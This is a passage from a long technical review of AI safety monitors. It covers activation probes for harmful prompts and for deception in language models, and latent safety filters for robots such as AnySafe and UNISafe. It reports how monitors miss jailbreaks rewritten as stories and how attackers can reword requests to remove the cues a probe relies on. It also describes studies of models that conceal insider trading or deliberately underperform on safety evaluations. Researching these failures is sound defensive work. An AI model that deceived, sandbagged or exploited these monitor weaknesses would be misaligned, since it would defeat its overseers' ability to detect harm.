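Using only the highest-scoring tokens solved the problem of missed attacks but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts, because a few tokens among 900,000 harmless ones are likely to score high. The researchers chose a compromise that takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. The researchers also had AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, try about 2,500 probe designs. The best one missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts.

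The failure on long inputs thus came largely from the rule for combining tokens, and a better rule mostly fixed it. The table's last two columns are more direct evidence of whether the probe follows harm or a cue. The chosen probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions but only 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, so security language raises its score. It also missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, compared with 9% of plainly worded ones. An automated check had confirmed that the rewritten prompts still produced harmful answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash had trouble with the same two groups, so the difficulty isn't unique to probes.

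Sending the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. A combination that cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything also had a lower error than Flash. The uncertainty around these results is wide. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a monitor can do well on it and still miss many attacks.

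### Refusal as a cue for harm

A cue can also come from the monitored model's own behaviour. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, so harm and refusal usually occur together. A probe trained on harmful requests the model refused and harmless ones it answered might learn to detect that the model is about to refuse, rather than that the request is harmful. It would then miss harmful requests that an attacker has persuaded the model to answer, which are the cases where a monitor is most needed.

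*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by adding harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. The study examined activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn. At the end of the instruction, activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to those for other accepted requests. Activations are usually taken at the end of the prompt, so a probe trained on them could easily learn refusal instead of harmfulness.

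The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Adding either direction to the activations could make the model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't tell from refusals alone that the two directions had different effects.

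To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, then asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". When the user wanted to make a bomb, the model normally answered "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should not make the model answer that a bomb could not cause harm. A reader of the researchers' online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" is not a real refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction seems to trigger words of refusal directly and may not represent a decision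 to decline.

A monitor that uses the harmfulness signal can catch attacks that suppress refusal. Zhao and colleagues report that such a monitor on Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. The signal also survived further training that made the model accept harmful requests. But *HARC* (2026) found that jailbreak attacks suppress both the harmfulness and refusal directions before the model begins its answer. The harmfulness direction also varies between kinds of harm, so a probe for one kind may not work for another.

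### What sets off a deception probe

False alarms can show which cue a probe has learned. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to detect deception from pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair contained the same factual statement, but one followed an instruction to pretend to be honest and the other an instruction to pretend to be deceptive, so the probe could not tell them apart by the wording of the reply. Its AUROC was above 0.96 on tests in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. But *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) points out that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play.

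Natarajan and colleagues used the same design on Gemma 2 9B. In one test, they told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. When asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before two crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. On a larger set of questions that put models under pressure to lie, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, worse than chance.

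von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested a closely related explanation on Llama 3.3 70B. In their test, the true answer disobeys an instruction and the false one obeys it. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two replies are "(13)" and "[11]". Two probes built from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' training data had AUROCs of 0.17 and 0.39 for recognising the true answer. All but one of the other earlier probes also scored below 0.5, and the exception scored zero on another of the team's tests. These probes had apparently learned to associate truth with obedience, which would also explain the Boeing false alarm.

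The remedy was again to add training examples that separate the cue from the concept. The team added questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, so that true answers were disobedient. The new probe scored 1.0 on the obedience test and on two other tests for known cues. It also scored 0.976 on a test where the model played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and the same character description came before both true and false replies. But a probe that passes tests for known cues can still rely on an unknown one. On Gemma 4, an older probe scored almost perfectly on all three cue tests but only 0.171 on the character test.

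*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) shows that a probe can fail on a new kind of deception even when the activations contain the information needed to detect it. A probe trained on role-played deception had an AUROC of 0.61 when tested on a model that deliberately underperformed. Yoo and Skapars then reduced the activations to 100 combined features and used labelled examples of underperformance to choose about 14 of them. A probe restricted to those features, but still trained only on role-play, scored 0.83. A developer facing a new kind of deception would not have such labels. When a language model chose the features from descriptions instead, the score rose only to 0.66.

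Whether an alarm is false can also depend on how deception is defined. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that it is unclear whether a model playing a dishonest character is deceiving anyone or just following instructions. The Boeing alarm is a clearer error because the answer was true.

### Tests that separate a cue from harm

Researchers can control for a suspected cue by comparing matched pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, that are otherwise as similar as possible. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) matches 100 harmful goals with 100 harmless ones by topic and takes the difference in activations within each pair. Without the matching, that difference could partly encode topic, such as whether a prompt is about chemistry. But matching by topic doesn't remove differences in tone or format.

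Researchers can also remove word cues automatically. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) started with 161,430 prompts labelled harmful and repeatedly kept the half that a word-based classifier was least able to distinguish from harmless ones. This kind of filter can increase the share of labelling errors, because a harmless prompt mislabelled as harmful is also hard to distinguish from harmless prompts.

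Another test is to leave out a whole category of harm during training. If a probe trained on malware and weapons also detects fraud, it cannot depend only on malware vocabulary, though it could still depend on a format common to all three, such as the "How do I" question. There is some evidence that models contain something more general that a probe could detect. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing the parameters involved in producing one kind of harmful answer substantially reduced other kinds too. However, that experiment concerns how models write harmful answers, and a probe on users' prompts may not use the same mechanism. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) offers more direct evidence that internal detectors can generalise to new data. Its detector, SIREN, did so on unseen benchmarks better than separate safety models.

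*Control labels* test whether a probe is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Hewitt and Liang introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A researcher trains the same type of probe on random labels and calculates:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random ones, so a probe that scores 97% and 55% has a selectivity of 42 percentage points. When a cue such as format accompanies a property, high selectivity doesn't establish that the model encodes the property, because the model also encodes format and a probe that uses only format can have high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in such cases when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property. Low selectivity is also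 inconclusive. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method reached 74% on randomly assigned word labels, and the researchers question whether such a score reflects only the probe's flexibility.

Shuffling the real labels within groups that share the cue is more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among steps at the same position in a model's reasoning, because position was the suspected cue. Probes trained on the real labels had a higher AUROC than those trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, so they had learned more than position. A developer could check a harm probe by shuffling labels within each topic or format, but would first have to suspect that the probe relied on that cue.

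Interventions such as the cake question test whether a direction affects what the model does, but they need a comparison with random directions because any large enough push can change an answer. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, pushed Llama-3.1-70B away from deception in a small set of scenarios where it had made things up. Learned directions made 86% to 97% of the answers honest, compared with an average of 35% for random ones.

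The same experiments show why an intervention alone cannot validate a probe. At the last token of the prompt, a probe for uninstructed deception had a balanced accuracy of only 53%, but directions taken from that token were the most effective for steering. A direction can therefore influence a model without being useful for detection. Removing a direction can also be a misleading test, because the model may encode the same information in other directions. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception, depending on the model.

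### When a cue is good enough

A developer may reasonably reply that it doesn't matter why a monitor works. As long as the cue accompanies harm, the probe will keep catching harm with little compute. Kramár and colleagues found a median AUROC of about 0.98 for attention probes on 12 public datasets where the training and test examples were alike. They suggest that this design may be the best choice where inputs don't change much in use. Natarajan and colleagues similarly found that deception probes trained and tested on the same type of deception had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets.

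This argument is strongest for a narrow service, such as a clinic's symptom form, whose users write in much the same way every day and gain nothing by avoiding the monitor. It is weak for misuse, because attackers can reword a harmful request to remove the cue. Ordinary changes, such as users pasting in long documents or the developer updating the monitored model, can also mean that the cue no longer accompanies harm. The old test set won't reveal this, because its examples still contain the cue. To find out, the developer has to label recent inputs and test the probe on them.

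## How to measure the match between a latent constraint and the real failure set

Labelling recent inputs is one way to check a learned constraint, but not the strongest. The value of a check depends largely on how independent it is of the data that produced the constraint.

### Five checks, from strongest to weakest

An *exactly computed unsafe set* is the strongest standard. Nakamura and colleagues used one for the simulated car, as did *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025). The comparison covers every state on a grid, including states absent from the recordings, and it tests the unsafe set as well as the failure set. But computing the set requires exact equations of motion, a formula for failure and a state with only a few coordinates, so nobody can do it for a bag of sweets or a conversation. Good results on the car support the method,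 but they don't test filters trained for harder tasks.

Independent measurements are the next best standard. An engineer can compare the constraint with a sensor it doesn't use, such as the infrared camera over the wax, or with the exact state inside a simulator. Nakamura and colleagues used simulator data to label failures when driving past two obstacles. Such measurements show whether the system has failed, but not whether failure has become unavoidable. A wax temperature of 70°C, for example, doesn't show whether the arm still has time to lift the pan.

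A simulator also lets researchers build the cases most likely to expose a mismatch. Mootz and colleagues made each of their 600 pairs of maze scenes by changing only the block's position. In the world model's latent space, the two scenes in a pair were typically about 0.001% as far apart as scenes from different pairs. The filter rejected the push in both scenes for 484 pairs and allowed it in both for the other 116, so the block's position never affected the filter's decision.

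The same team proposed a measure that needs only labelled recordings. They sorted the latent states into 100 groups of similar states and the actions into nine groups, giving 900 cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must block at least that share of safe actions to stop every recorded hazard. The overlap was 96–97% for the world model's latent state and 44–46% for the separate safety encoder. With 200 groups of latent states, it fell to 84–86% and 37%. Because the overlap depends on the number of groups, it is useful for comparing encoders on the same cells but means little by itself. The trained filters could distinguish cases within a cell, and they blocked only 30% and 16% of safe actions, respectively.

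A low prediction error cannot replace these tests. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues examined encoders for a cart that balances a pole. They could tell which encoders supported a meaningful safety bound from how much safety varied among states with the same latent state, but not from the prediction error.

A *closed-loop test* runs the complete system and counts real failures. It tests the sensors, predictions, threshold and fallback action together, but only in the situations that come up during the runs. A failure count can mislead without a measure of usefulness, as the maze results show. The first two columns cover the 109 runs in which the ball could reach its goal, and the last two cover all 150.

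| Filter | Reached the goal | Stopped short | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| World model's latent state | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| Exact simulator state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

The filter that could not detect the block had fewer collisions overall than the one that could (4% against 7%), because it often stopped the ball before it had gone far. Nobody can run this test for the gravest harms, so the biology trial had to use a harmless laboratory virus as a stand-in.

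Expert labels are weaker because they record judgements about harm rather than observed harm. Experts can also disagree, as the three psychiatrists did.

Testing on held-out data from the same source is the weakest check. It can catch a classifier that has memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned a cue common to the whole collection. Relying on such a cue is how Wang and colleagues' probes could score so well before failing on HarmBench.

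The checks are ordered by how directly they measure failure. A developer choosing between two filters for a real robot arm may still learn more from 50 runs on that arm than from an exact comparison on a toy car.

### When harm is rare

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harm is rare enough. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate. In a million conversations, the expected numbers are:

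| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are true, or about 1%. In general, if r is recall, f the false positive rate and p the share of cases that are harmful (the *base rate*), then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Raising recall to 100% would add one true alarm. For half the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks, and concluded that the false alarm rate limits how well such software can perform.

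Later measurements fit the argument. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study of a working security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. True attacks accounted for 0.01% of them. Another 49% correctly matched a detection rule, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. A better classifier of the same activity might not remove those alerts, because the reason lies outside the data it examines.

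AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a defence that stops 90% of attacks when one interaction in 1,000 is an attack. If the defence wrongly interferes with one harmless interaction in 1,000, its precision is 47.4%. If it wrongly interferes with one in 100, the formula above gives a precision of only about 8%. The paper recommends reporting precision for a range of base rates, since developers rarely know the true rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* notes that conversations suggesting psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers.

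A precision of 1% can still be useful if an alarm triggers a quick second check instead of a refusal. In the example, the monitor reduces the number of conversations that need a closer look from a million to about 10,000. The same precision would be unacceptable if each alarm locked a user's account.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether the developer counts calls or episodes. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe that should raise an alarm before an AI agent leaks information. At a threshold where about 5% of ordinary calls triggered an alarm, 64% of harmless episodes with 20 calls would have at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. With a stricter threshold that raised an alarm in about 5% of harmless episodes, the probe caught only about a third of the leaking episodes before the first leak. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026)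 therefore treats what information a probe can extract and how well a fixed alarm rule performs as separate questions that need separate tests.

### How much a run without failures proves

A filter that never fails in testing may still fail in use. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

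p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With the smoother-margin filter, the arm spilled no sweets in 60 trials, so its true spill rate could be as high as about 5%. The same filter had no collisions in 100 simulated drives, so its true collision rate could be as high as about 3%. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 runs, a team would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

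The trials must also be independent and resemble later use. The 60 trials with the arm began from only three positions, so they provide less evidence about other positions than 60 trials from different positions would.

Recall is hard to measure for a monitor of rare harms. A monitor that catches all of 300 harmful conversations has a miss rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But if one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, someone would have to label about three million random conversations to find those 300. Developers therefore collect or write harmful examples. Recall measured this way applies to those examples, which may differ from the harmful conversations in real traffic.

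### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) used conformal prediction to set the threshold of a safety filter whose constraint the user can change while the robot is running. The user supplies an image of an outcome to avoid, such as chocolates in one corner of a table. The encoder turns the image into a latent state z_c, and the filter must keep the robot's latent state z from becoming too similar to z_c.

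The filter measures closeness with cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1:

sim(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The raw latent states gave poor results because similarity between them did not match what users meant by a similar outcome. A latent state describes the whole image, but the user cares about where the chocolates are. Two images with the chocolates in different places can still have very similar latent states.

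To fix this, the researchers trained a *projector*, a small network P that converts latent states into a new list of numbers. For the simulated car, each training example was a pair of images with a target similarity. The target was 1 if the car was in the same place in both images and fell as the distance between the two positions grew. For the real arm, they calculated the targets from the positions of the objects in the image. The margin function is then

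l(z; z_c) = −sim(P(z), P(z_c))

and the latent failure set contains every z for which l is at most a threshold δ.

To choose δ, the researchers collected held-out pairs of images that count as similar under the user's definition. For the car, that meant positions within half a metre of each other. They calculated l for each of the N pairs, sorted the results from smallest to largest, and set δ to the value in position

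⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉

where α is the permitted miss rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With N = 99 and α = 5%, the position is 0.95 × 100 = 95. If the 95th value is −0.62, every state with a similarity of at least 0.62 counts as a failure.

The reasoning behind the rule is simple. A new similar pair would bring the total to 100. If it comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95 and therefore at or below δ. This gives the recall guarantee:

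P( l(z; z′) ≤ δ, given that the pair is similar ) ≥ 1 − α

At least 19 pairs are necessary for a 5% miss rate. With 18, the rule asks for the 19th value, which doesn't exist.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives the distribution of true coverage for a single set. For N = 99 and α = 5%, this distribution implies a true miss rate between about 2% and 9% for nine calibration sets in ten. A developer who calibrates once could get a miss rate at either end of that range, and only a larger calibration set narrows the range.

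The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, and it can hold even when the miss rate for one kind of hazard is high, as it was for the block in the maze.

### How well AnySafe worked

Agrawal and colleagues compared several filters with exactly computed unsafe sets for the simulated car. Judging by the precision figures, they treat "safe" as the positive class, so their false positive rate is the share of unsafe states that a filter labels safe. The last column shows how often the safety policy kept the car out of the failure set from a safe starting state.

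| Filter | Unsafe states passed | Safe states blocked | Runs kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state, one fixed constraint | 3.0% | 1.8% | 96.0% |
| Exact state, any constraint | 5.0% | 2.3% | 98.8% |
| Latent state, one fixed constraint | 4.1% | 2.9% | 90.8% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 0.9% | 83.6% |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 3.4% | 92.4% |

Without the projector, AnySafe's filter passed almost half the unsafe states. With the projector, it handled 50 different constraint images and kept the car safe about as often as a filter trained for one constraint, but it passed twice the share of unsafe states that the single-constraint filter did.

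The projector was useful for measuring similarity, but it did not fully describe the car. When the researchers gave the filter only projected states, the safety policy kept the car safe in just 50.4% of runs. The projector kept the car's position but discarded its heading, which the filter needs to predict where the car will go.

Changing the calibration labels changed the size of the forbidden region as intended. With radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's average closest approach to the centre was 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres. However, between 8% and 12% of runs failed at each radius, which the averages don't show.

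In a real-world test, a person steered a robot arm that swept chocolates on a table with a brush. The researchers recorded 30 sweeps towards forbidden regions and replayed them with the AnySafe filter on. They report that the chocolates came closer than the threshold less than 2% of the time. They had also trained separate fixed filters for three regions, and they tested a new region between two of these. AnySafe detected the new region, but none of the fixed filters did.

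### Where the guarantee stops

For the car, Agrawal and colleagues set α to 0.5%, yet the filter passed 8.2% of unsafe states. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because α applies to the similarity score for pairs of images that are already close, while the 8.2% applies to the value function V, which must also identify states from which the car can no longer avoid the forbidden region.

The calibration sets a threshold for l, but the running filter applies it to V. The researchers prove that this is valid if V exactly solves the discounted safety Bellman equation in the latent space. Subtracting δ from l everywhere then subtracts δ from V everywhere, so V doesn't need to be retrained for each threshold. But reinforcement learning gives only an approximate V, and the researchers assume that its errors are small. The comparison with the exact unsafe set is a better guide to those errors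 than the recall guarantee.

Calibrating V directly requires information about which states are really unsafe. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses conformal prediction to correct V so that, with a chosen level of confidence, at most a chosen share of the states the corrected function accepts are unsafe.

The rule also assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that reordering the calibration examples and the new one wouldn't change their joint probability. AnySafe draws its calibration pairs from a shared pool of images. The 3,000 images for the car could form about 4.5 million pairs, but one unusual image could affect thousands of them, so the pairs aren't 4.5 million independent pieces of evidence. Mootz and colleagues avoided this problem by taking one hazard from each of 598 recorded episodes. Kim and colleagues likewise used one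 action sequence from each recorded spill.

A well-chosen calibration set can stop being representative once the filter is in use. For example, the maze calibration used random pushes, but the planner chooses pushes that lead towards a goal. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold during use, but it bounds the long-run average error rate, not the risk of the next action.

### A constraint that did not survive decoding

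A constraint imposed in a latent space can also fail to hold in the final output. In *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026) used diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise. They required a 50-by-70-pixel patch in a generated image of a bedroom to match a given picture of a window. At each step, the program made the smallest correction that kept every pixel in the patch within a limit that tightened as the image took shape. When the model worked directly on pixels, the finished images always satisfied the constraint.

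The researchers then tried the same constraint on Stable Diffusion v1.5. This model generates a latent state of 16,384 numbers, which a decoder expands into an image of 786,432 numbers. A distinct region appeared in the right place, but it was blurred, had the wrong colours and blended into the room. They attribute these flaws to the decoder, which adds its own distortions and can turn different latent states into nearly the same image.

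That explanation seems incomplete. The latent constraint was h(D(z)) ≥ 0, where D is the decoder and h is the original pixel constraint, so any latent state that satisfied it would decode to an acceptable image. The blurred patch therefore suggests that the corrections never reached the latent safe set. Each correction relies on a linear approximation, which may be poor for a decoder, and there may be no latent state that decodes to the exact window. In either case, the failure was found only by examining the decoded image.

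Gadginmath and colleagues also tried using neural classifiers as barriers for constraints that have no formula, such as a ban on inappropriate images. The classifiers sometimes rated unsafe images as safe, so the filter did not intervene. The researchers describe their guarantee as "only as meaningful as the barrier function that encodes it".

### From a component to a whole system

A bound on one decision doesn't directly give a bound on a whole run. Suppose a filter passes 2% of hazardous actions and the planner proposes 20 of them in a run. If the errors are independent, the chance that the filter passes at least one is 33%. Safety over the run also depends on the fallback action working whenever the filter triggers it.

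Tabbara and colleagues studied both problems in a simulated overtaking task with three vehicles. They trained five value functions, each with its own safety policy, on the exact positions and speeds of the vehicles. To calibrate a value function, they collected 10,000 states, ran the safety policy from each one, and measured how far the function had overestimated the outcome. They then subtracted a correction that covered 94% of these errors. The filter switched to the safety policy whenever the corrected value of the next state was zero or less. Each filter drove 50 times:

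| Value function | Correction | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 46% |
| Function 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Function 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Function 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Function 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Function 2 | 2.37 | 22% |

The filters with larger corrections should have been more cautious, but they failed more often. According to the researchers, this happens because a large correction makes the filter switch to the safety policy early, when the car is still far from danger. That policy had trained mainly on states close to danger, so it could behave unpredictably. But a large correction also means that the value function was inaccurate to begin with, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

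The team therefore added a test of the complete controller. They fix the filter, its threshold and its safety policy, run n new trials from random starting states, and count the k trials that fail. The probability that a future run is safe follows a Beta(n − k, k + 1) distribution. If no trials fail, the lower 5% point of this distribution again gives the 3/n limit on the failure rate. A controller that combined all five value functions failed in 2 of 50 runs, so the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 12%.

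Lutkus and colleagues suggest using conformal prediction to estimate errors in the latent dynamics, which would provide assurance for another component. Testing whole runs includes the effects of those errors without measuring them separately, but the results apply only to the controller and conditions tested. For a language model, the system also includes the people who handle the alarms. A probe with 99% recall prevents little harm if reviewers have time to check only a tenth of the 10,098 alarms, or if the answer reaches the user before anyone reads the alarm.

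## What happens when the world model predicts wrongly

A latent safety filter overrides an action only if the world model predicts that the action leads to the unsafe set. If the predicted path never gets there, even a perfect failure boundary cannot help. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, May 2025), which introduced a filter called UNISafe, gives an example. A simulated car must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but none of the training recordings show the car entering the rectangle. When the world model predicts what happens if the car drives into the rectangle, the car enters it and then jumps to a safe place outside. A classifier would be right to call the last predicted image safe, even though the model mispredicted the step that led to it.

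Robotics researchers call such a prediction a hallucination. *MEND* (2026) counts a predicted path as free of hallucination only if the real dynamics allow every state along it. Hallucinations also distort the filter's training. The safety policy learns by trial and error inside the world model, where the rectangle looks like a good escape route, so it can learn to choose actions whose outcomes the world model predicts wrongly.

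### Counting unfamiliar predictions as failures

UNISafe adds an *ensemble* to the world model, a group of separate networks that learn from the same recordings to predict the next latent state from the present one and the action. It uses ten networks for the car and five for a robot arm, each starting from different random weights. Their predictions end up similar where the recordings contain many similar examples, but tend to differ where examples are scarce, because the starting weights then have more influence. The amount of disagreement can therefore serve as a measure of how uncertain the predictions are due to a lack of data.

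Ignorance is different from chance. If a block could fall either way, a well-trained network should predict a wide range of outcomes, and more data would not narrow it. Each network in the ensemble therefore predicts an average and a spread, and the disagreement u is

u = H(all predictions pooled) − average of H(each prediction)

H is a form of entropy, which is higher for a wider range of outcomes. Suppose two networks predict a block's position, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If their average predictions are the same, u is 0. If the averages are 2 cm apart, u is 0.38, and as they move further apart u approaches 0.69, the maximum for two networks. If each standard deviation is 5 cm instead, the same 2 cm gap gives a u of only 0.02, because the two wide ranges overlap almost completely.

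UNISafe counts a transition as unfamiliar when u exceeds a threshold ε, which is set by conformal prediction. Unfamiliar transitions are by definition missing from the data, so UNISafe calibrates ε on held-out recordings of familiar ones. For the car, ε should be high enough that, in at least 95% of new familiar recordings, u exceeds it on no more than 5% of steps. AnySafe used conformal prediction to limit the share of hazards that the constraint missed. UNISafe uses it to limit false alarms, and nothing bounds the share of unfamiliar transitions that the filter misses.

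UNISafe then changes the margin function to

min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the transition is unfamiliar. The safety Bellman equation spreads both kinds of negative value backwards, so the robot also avoids actions that would lead to an unfamiliar transition several steps later. If even the safety policy's own action is unfamiliar, the robot can halt and ask for a person.

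The disagreement depends on the present state and the action, not on whether the predicted state looks normal. This matters because hallucinated states often look normal. One test compared several filters with the exact unsafe set for a car whose recordings never entered the forbidden zones. A filter that checked only whether predicted states looked familiar passed 44% of the unsafe states, while UNISafe passed 5%. UNISafe's result depended on the calibration, and raising ε by 0.3 increased it to 56%.

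### Fewer toppled blocks and more unfinished tasks

In a simulated task, an arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block stays on the bottom one. The researchers ran each filter from 1,000 random starting conditions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
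| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The method in the last row uses a measure that doesn't separate the model's ignorance from chance. It had the lowest failure rate in the comparison, although the paper attributes the lowest rate to the standard version of UNISafe. But it left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished, because unpredictable contact between blocks made the robot stop. Someone who considers a toppled stack much worse than an unfinished task might still choose it.

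With a different task policy, trained to imitate successful runs, the plain filter raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%. UNISafe lowered the failure rate to 15%, but it also raised the share of unfinished runs from 4% to 28%, so the success rate improved only from 52% to 57%.

The researchers also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm that pulls blocks from a Jenga tower. They replayed 50 recordings in which the tower had collapsed and let the filters intervene. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the plain filter, even though they had set the plain filter's threshold higher to make it more cautious. The recorded actions don't adapt to the filter's interventions, so the test shows that UNISafe can interrupt a bad sequence of actions, but not how well a person or a policy could finish the game with it.

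UNISafe's advantage over the plain filter shrinks as the training data improve. For the car with a single round obstacle, the data combined 1,000 cautious drives with varying numbers of random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. With 50 random drives, the plain filter had a balanced accuracy of 84% and UNISafe 93%. With 500, both reached 97%.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy acknowledge that the world model can wrongly predict even a familiar transition. They also note that their statistical guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not the safety of the whole system.

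### Predictors that agree and are wrong

Cao and Bansal built a case in which the predictions are wrong and the ensemble doesn't detect the error. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives at normal speed, then added the slippery patch on which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. When the car entered the patch at step 10, UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit the obstacle. Cao and Bansal then mapped the score across positions and headings and found no noticeable difference between the patch and the area around it.

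This is expected, given how an ensemble learns. In every recording, a car at that position with that steering moved at the normal speed, so the networks had enough examples to all predict that speed, even though it was no longer correct. Cao and Bansal call such an ensemble "confidently wrong".

Disagreement can also mislead when nothing in the world has changed. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent state-space model, the type of world model used in both UNISafe and the slippery-car test. They trained it on four simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a two-legged figure run. From each starting state, the model predicted 50 steps ahead without seeing new images. The researchers then carried out the same actions in the simulator and measured how far the predicted body positions were from those in the simulator.

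The prediction error grew over the 50 steps, but the disagreement between the networks did not. From familiar starting states, disagreement stayed low throughout. From unfamiliar ones, it started high and soon fell to the same low level, while the predictions remained wrong. The researchers attribute this to the model's predictions drifting towards latent states that were common in training. The networks' predictions agree in those states, but the real robot isn't in one of them. The jumping car fits this explanation.

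The fall in disagreement from unfamiliar states is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers picked those states for their unusually high disagreement, and an extreme value is often followed by a more ordinary one. This does not affect the results from familiar states, where the error also grew without a rise in disagreement. Berger and colleagues describe their plots of the drift as observations, not definitive findings. They suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone would not solve the problem and that the latent dynamics may have to change.

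The same drift made the model too optimistic about rewards, apparently because the robot was also doing well in the common latent states. A safety filter could make a similar error if most of its recordings showed safe behaviour, but the study did not test one.

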